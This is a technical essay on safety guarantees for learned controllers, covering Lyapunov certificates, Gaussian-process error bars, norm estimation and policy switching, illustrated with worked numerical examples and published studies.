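Suppose the model is x' = 2x + u and the designer uses the model's optimal policy, u = −1.618x. If the true system is x' = ax + u, each step multiplies the state by a − 1.618, so the policy stabilises every system with a between 0.618 and 2.618. At a = 2.7, the state grows by 8% per step and V = 4.236x² grows by 17%, whereas under the model V would fall to 15% of its previous value.

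The policy also fails if a is too small. The system x' = 0.6x + u converges with no action, but under u = −1.618x the next state is −1.018x, so the state changes sign at every step and slowly grows in magnitude.

A single measurement from x = 1 would reveal this model's error, because the model predicts 0.382 but the state moves to 1.082 when a = 2.7. Errors are more dangerous at states and actions that nobody has measured.

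To see how much error the proof tolerates, let V be the model's exact undiscounted value function, so that V falls by the stage cost r on the model. Let ε(x) be the distance between the real and the predicted next state, and L_V the Lipschitz constant of V. The values of V at these two states differ by at most L_V ε(x), which is also the step behind the upper bound that Berkenkamp and colleagues check. On the real system, therefore,

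V(x') − V(x) ≤ −r(x, π(x)) + L_V ε(x).

The inequality guarantees a decrease only where the stage cost exceeds L_V ε(x). (If V is an approximate critic, its Bellman residual uses up part of the same margin.)

The guarantee fails near the target because the stage cost goes to zero there, so with a constant model error, L_V ε(x) eventually exceeds it. For states between −1 and 1, L_V is 8.47, and with a constant error of 0.01, a decrease is not guaranteed within 0.15 of the target. The guarantee can also fail in regions without data. If the error bar there is still 2, L_V ε(x) is at least 17, while the stage cost at x = 1 is 3.6.

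Some of this loss comes from the choice of V. The function √V = 2.058|x| is also a Lyapunov function, and with it the condition becomes ε(x) < 0.618|x|. A constant error of 0.01 then violates the condition only within 0.016 of the target, which is the distance at which the state settles. If the error is instead a wrong coefficient, the same condition gives the coefficient's true upper limit of 2.618.

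The guarantee can fail when the learned model's error bars are too narrow, because the certified region may then include states from which the real system diverges. Wide error bars only shrink the certified region.

### Gaussian-process error bars

Berkenkamp and colleagues fix the multiplier β on the standard deviation. Other implementations also fix it, at 2, 3 or 4. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) tests how often such a fixed multiplier fails.

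The first test used 100 random functions on the interval from −2 to 2, each with a norm of 10 in the function space that the kernel defines. For each function, the researchers drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements, fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel, and checked whether error bars with β = 2 contained the whole function. Across the 100 functions, the error bars missed part of the function for an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets, with a standard deviation of 3,882.

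All the measurements came from between 0 and 1, a quarter of the interval. Far from the measurements, the error bars return to their original width of ±2, but a function of norm 10 can reach 10. Whether the function goes outside the error bars there depends more on the function than on the data, which probably explains the large standard deviation.

The second test used SafeOpt, an algorithm for tuning a controller on a real machine. SafeOpt tries only settings whose error bars lie above a safety threshold. Each row of the table covers 10,000 runs on the same function.

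| Multiplier β | Assumed norm | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | not used | 2,862 |
| From the theorem | the true norm | 0 |
| From the theorem | 2.5, which is too low | 1,338 |

The theorem allowed 1% of runs to be unsafe, or 100 in this test. The guarantee held when the assumed norm was right and failed badly when it was too low. In practice nobody knows the norm. The paper reviews the known formulas for it and finds none that can be computed from ordinary engineering knowledge. Guessing high can stop learning, because the error bars may become so wide that no new setting counts as safe.

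Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, had already made the theorem easier to use. Their formula uses the measurements actually taken:

β = B + R√(ln det(K + λI) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

B is the norm bound, R the noise level, K the matrix of kernel values between the measured points, and λ the larger of 1 and the model's noise variance. With 50 measurements and a standard smooth kernel, β was between 4.2 and 4.9, roughly twice the usual fixed value. For each of 50 functions, the error bars contained the true function in all 10,000 data sets.

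This result requires the right length-scale, the kernel setting for the distance over which function values stay correlated. In another test, the true functions had a length-scale of 0.2, but the model used 0.5. The error bars failed more often than permitted for 6 of the 50 functions when the permitted failure rate was 1%, and for 13 when it was 0.01%.

Assuming too short a length-scale is less dangerous, but the same function has a larger norm under the shorter length-scale, so B has to grow too. The norm can grow by a factor of up to (true/assumed)^(d/2), where d is the number of inputs. For a true length-scale of 0.5 and an assumed one of 0.2, this factor is 1.6 with one input and about 16 with six. Fiedler and colleagues overlook this when they state that the theorem holds without any change. Their test of this case found no violations, probably because the bound was loose.

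They also derive error bars that allow for a wrong kernel. These never failed in the test with the long length-scale, but their average width was about 95. The function in their illustration has norm 2, so its absolute value can't exceed 2. For such a function, the norm alone gives a tighter bound than these error bars.

Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2021), in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, estimate a range of plausible length-scales from the data and use the standard deviation for the shortest length-scale. They then measure how many test points fall outside the error bars.

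| Data set | Training points | Standard Gaussian process | Capone and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, 21 inputs | 850 | 98% | 8% |
| Robot arm, 21 inputs | 10,000 | 97% | 1% |
| House prices, 13 inputs | 50 | 41% | 19% |
| House prices, 13 inputs | 450 | 48% | 35% |

More data hardly helped the standard model on the robot arm. The theorem's multiplier was too large to be practical, so both methods used √2 standard deviations instead, and the theorem covers none of the results. A correct Gaussian error bar of that width misses about 16% of the time. The new method's miss rate was well below this on the robot arm, but not on the house-price data.

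Capone and colleagues tested a controller on a simulated one-link arm using only 10 data points. They set the controller's gains higher where the error bars were wider. Over 100 runs, this brought the tracking error within the chosen limit, while gains based on two other kinds of Gaussian process did not. Unlike the norm-based guarantee, theirs assumes that the true function is a random draw from a Gaussian process. The stated probability is therefore partly over systems that the designer might have faced, which is less reassuring to someone with a single machine.

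### Estimating the norm, or doing without it

Finite data give only a lower bound on the true function's norm. This bound is the norm of the smoothest function through the measured points, which can be computed exactly, and it rises as the points get denser. In *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) fit a curve to this rise and extrapolate it to infinitely dense points. Their second method estimates an upper bound by adding up the remaining increases.

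In the 16 tests where the true norm was known and finite, the estimated upper bound was within 0.6% of it. Wenzel and colleagues report that the estimate was never too low, but their table has one exception. For sin(2πx) and the roughest kernel, the estimate is 4.49873 and the true norm is 4.49880. The shortfall is tiny, but it shows that with finite data the method only estimates the upper bound. Wenzel and colleagues describe the method as partly heuristic.

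The method needs noise-free measurements on a dense grid over the whole domain, with up to 513 points for one input and 6,561 for two. This requirement suits the paper's control example, which approximates a known but slow controller with a faster one. A robot with unknown dynamics can't yet take measurements everywhere safely, so the method doesn't suit it.

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) estimates the norm during learning. It generates random functions and uses their norms to find a value that the true norm is unlikely to exceed. The proof assumes that the true norm and the random functions' norms are independent draws from the same distribution, an assumption that is as hard to check as the norm itself.

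*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* takes a more practical approach, basing safety on limits on the function's slope and the noise instead of on the norm. The Gaussian process is then used only to choose what to try next, so a poorly chosen β can slow learning but can't make it unsafe.

The same idea works for a Lyapunov check. In the running example, let F(x) be the next state under a fixed policy. Suppose that the slope of F is between −2 and 2, the measurement noise is at most 0.01, and a measurement at x = 1 gives 0.39. Then F(x) lies within 0.01 + 2|x − 1| of 0.39 for any x. This one measurement is enough to prove that |F(x)| is less than |x| for every x between 0.8 and 1.6.

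The proof does not apply if the true slope exceeds 2. But an engineer can often derive a limit on the slope from physics or a detailed simulation, while nobody knows how to derive a limit on the norm this way. The grid check of Berkenkamp and colleagues already requires Lipschitz constants, so the main extra assumption is bounded noise.

### Neural-network models and policies that exploit them

The safety theorem of Berkenkamp and colleagues holds for any calibrated model, so in principle the model could be a neural network. But no comparable theorem gives a value of β for neural networks. A common substitute is the disagreement among an ensemble of networks trained on the same data.

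The networks in an ensemble can all make the same wrong prediction. Suppose a motor can't push harder than 1 in either direction, and the data contain only actions between −1 and 1. Every network may learn x' = 2x + u and extrapolate it to larger actions. At x = 1.5, the policy u = −1.618x outputs −2.43, and all the networks predict a next state of 0.57. The motor delivers only −1, so the state moves to 2.

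Optimising a policy against the model makes such errors more likely to matter, because the optimiser tends to select actions that the model predicts to be better than they are. Suppose 100 actions at one state all lead to the same true value of V, and the model predicts each value with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation s. The action with the lowest predicted value then has a true value 2.5s higher than predicted, on average. The model underestimates V by more than 2s for only 2.3% of the actions, but it does so for the chosen action 90% of the time. An error bar that is right for most actions is therefore not enough for a guarantee.

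Offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy from recorded data alone, often penalises uncertain predictions. Shen and colleagues note that such penalties, used in methods like MOPO and MOBILE, help to control what the policy does outside the data but don't establish that the model is accurate everywhere. In the motor example, the penalty would be close to zero because the networks' predictions agree.

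Conformal prediction offers a narrower guarantee that holds for any model. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova, 2026) uses it for safety guarantees over a finite horizon. The method records the model's error in k independent trials. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the next trial is no larger than the rth smallest recorded error, where r is (k + 1)(1 − δ) rounded up. For δ = 1% this requires at least 99 trials, and with exactly 99 the bound is the largest error recorded.

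If each trial is a whole run of the system, scored by its worst one-step error, the bound can cover a whole future run. But that run must come from the same distribution as the trials. Changing the policy changes the distribution, and a policy that exploits model errors will drive the system to states where they are larger. The designer would have to repeat the trials for every new policy, and the trials themselves may be dangerous.

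According to *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022), a hard guarantee requires a model that covers everything the real system might do, and the approach does not apply where no such model exists. In the running example, such a model could be x' = ax + u + w with a between 1.8 and 2.2 and w between −0.1 and 0.1. Under u = −1.618x, every system in this set ends up within 0.24 of the target. All the provably safe methods in the paper's benchmark, on a pendulum and a quadrotor, were safe. Measurements can show that a set is too small, but no finite number of them can prove that it is large enough to cover the real system.

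### The cost of checking a grid

With 200 cells per dimension, a grid has 40,000 cells for two state variables and 6.4 × 10¹³ for six. At a million cells per second, checking the whole grid takes 0.04 seconds for two variables and about two years for six.

The cells also become coarser by the theorem's measure of distance, which Berkenkamp and colleagues define as the sum of the differences in all coordinates. If every variable ranges from −1 to 1, the corner of a cell is 0.01 from its centre with two variables and 0.03 with six, so the extra margin that the check requires at each grid point triples. Restoring the original margin takes 600 cells per dimension, or 4.7 × 10¹⁶ in total.

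Without the margin, checking only the grid points can miss a state between them where the system gets stuck. In the one-variable example, suppose the state halves at every grid point, but the system gets stuck at a state near 0.5, midway between two of them. With grid points 0.01 apart, the next state would have to change by 0.25 over a distance of 0.005, which is a slope of 50. A smooth system has no such slope, but one with dry friction or a mechanical stop might.

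Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, call gridding prohibitive even in moderate dimensions and replace it with a local search from random starting points. This works because their algorithm only has to check whether the next setting it tries is safe. A region-of-attraction guarantee must hold for every state in the region, so replacing the grid with local search would give up the proof.

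Vahs and colleagues criticize certificates learned by dense sampling for the same reason. They instead train a value function by reinforcement learning, which concentrates training on states that the system visits. They give conditions under which the value function is a valid Lyapunov function, but a trained approximation still has to be verified separately.

### Noise, hidden states and changing systems

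Berkenkamp and colleagues assume deterministic dynamics with noise only in the measurements. If the dynamics themselves are noisy, more data can make the certificate misleading. For example, if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, then 10,000 measurements at one state–action pair reduce the standard deviation of the estimated mean to about 0.001, but the next state still typically differs from that mean by about 0.1. A check that uses only the uncertainty in the mean would certify convergence almost to the target, but the noise prevents the real system from converging that closely.

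The usual remedy is to require a decrease on average. Vahs and colleagues use a function W that is positive outside a goal set and zero or negative inside it. Outside the set, the expected next value of W must be at most c times its current value, for some c below 1. They state that the system then converges to the goal set with probability 1.

If the noise never stops, this guarantee can mean only that the system reaches the goal set, not that it stays there. In the running example with noise of standard deviation s and u = −1.618x, W = x² − 1.21s² satisfies the condition for the goal set |x| ≤ 1.1s. If the noise is Gaussian, the state still spends about 31% of its time outside that set in the long run, because the condition does not restrict the state's behavior inside the set.

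The controller often doesn't know the exact state either. If it acts on an estimate with error e, the optimal policy gives x' = 0.382x − 1.618e. An error of up to 0.1 can then keep the state as far as 0.26 from the target, or 2.6 times the maximum error. The survey by Krasowski and colleagues assumes an observable state and leaves this case to other methods.

Vahs and colleagues designed a controller that works with a belief, a probability distribution over the possible states. Their Lyapunov function measures how uncertain the belief is, so the controller lowers it by gathering information. On a space-robotics platform, a robot with an unknown starting position located itself by bumping into walls, then drove to its goal. The method ran in real time with beliefs described by more than 10,000 numbers. But updating a belief requires a model of the dynamics and the sensors, and if that model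 is wrong, the belief can concentrate on the wrong state.

A system can also change after learning. Suppose the designer has 1,000 measurements at a = 2, and wear then raises a to 2.7. After another 100 measurements at states of similar size, a least-squares estimate has moved only to 2.06, and the reported uncertainty has shrunk. Berkenkamp and colleagues' theoretical algorithm never withdraws a certificate because of a later estimate. This rule is also sound only if the system stays the same.

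A contradiction between old and new confidence intervals is at least a useful warning, and the controller can respond by discarding the old data and falling back on a cautious policy. Another option is a policy that tolerates the whole expected range. In the running example, u = −kx stabilises every a between k − 1 and k + 1, even if a varies from step to step, as long as it stays some fixed distance from both ends. This range always has width 2, so if a can vary by more than that, no fixed linear policy is enough and the controller has to adapt.

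### Certified policies that change

Most of these certificates are for one fixed policy. In October 2026, Shen and colleagues published one that needs no model of the dynamics. It estimates the decrease of a function W directly from recorded transitions. If the estimated decrease is at least σ(x), the real change in W is at most

−σ(x) + Δ_dec + Δ_in.

Δ_dec is the largest error in the estimated decrease anywhere in the region. Δ_in is the largest change in W at the next state that results from giving the policy an estimated input instead of the true one. (In their theory, x stands for the parameters of a state distribution, such as its mean.)

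In the running example, take W = |x| and u = −1.618x, with an estimated decrease of 0.618|x|. If Δ_dec is 0.02 and the input is accurate to 0.05, Δ_in is 0.081, and the certificate guarantees a decrease at distances above 0.16 from the target. Δ_dec has to be a bound for the whole region, so estimating the decrease directly still leaves a calibration problem, but for W instead of the dynamics.

Shen and colleagues again limit the guarantee to a fixed policy, and here also to a fixed W. A system with two state variables shows what can go wrong during updates. The action sets the next values of both variables. Policy A gives x₁' = 2x₂ and x₂' = 0. Policy B gives x₁' = 0 and x₂' = 2x₁. Either policy alone brings every state to zero within two steps.

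Alternating between policies A and B, starting with A at (0, 1), moves the state to (2, 0), then (0, 4), then (8, 0), doubling its distance from the origin at every step. With stage cost x₁² + x₂², the value functions are V_A = x₁² + 5x₂² and V_B = 5x₁² + x₂², and each is a valid Lyapunov function for its own policy. Policy A lowers V_A from 5 to 4 on the first step, but at the switch to policy B the relevant value rises to V_B = 20. Policy B lowers V_B to 16, and the switch back to policy A raises the relevant value to V_A = 80.

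Exact policy iteration avoids this because each new policy has a value no higher than the old one at every state. Here policy A has the lower value from (1, 0) and policy B has the lower value from (0, 1), so neither improves on the other. With a learned model, an update may lower the value in the model but not in the real system. A safer rule is to switch only when the new function's value at the current state is no higher than the old function's. In the example, this rule would keep policy A running until the state reached zero.

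Even if every policy in a sequence has a correct certificate, the limiting policy may not drive the state to zero. In the running example, let the n-th policy be u = −(1 + 1/n)x, which multiplies the state by 1 − 1/n. Every policy in the sequence stabilises the system, and the estimation errors could shrink to zero as data accumulate, but the policies approach u = −x, which leaves the state unchanged. Shen and colleagues therefore require the limiting policy itself to satisfy a strict decrease condition.
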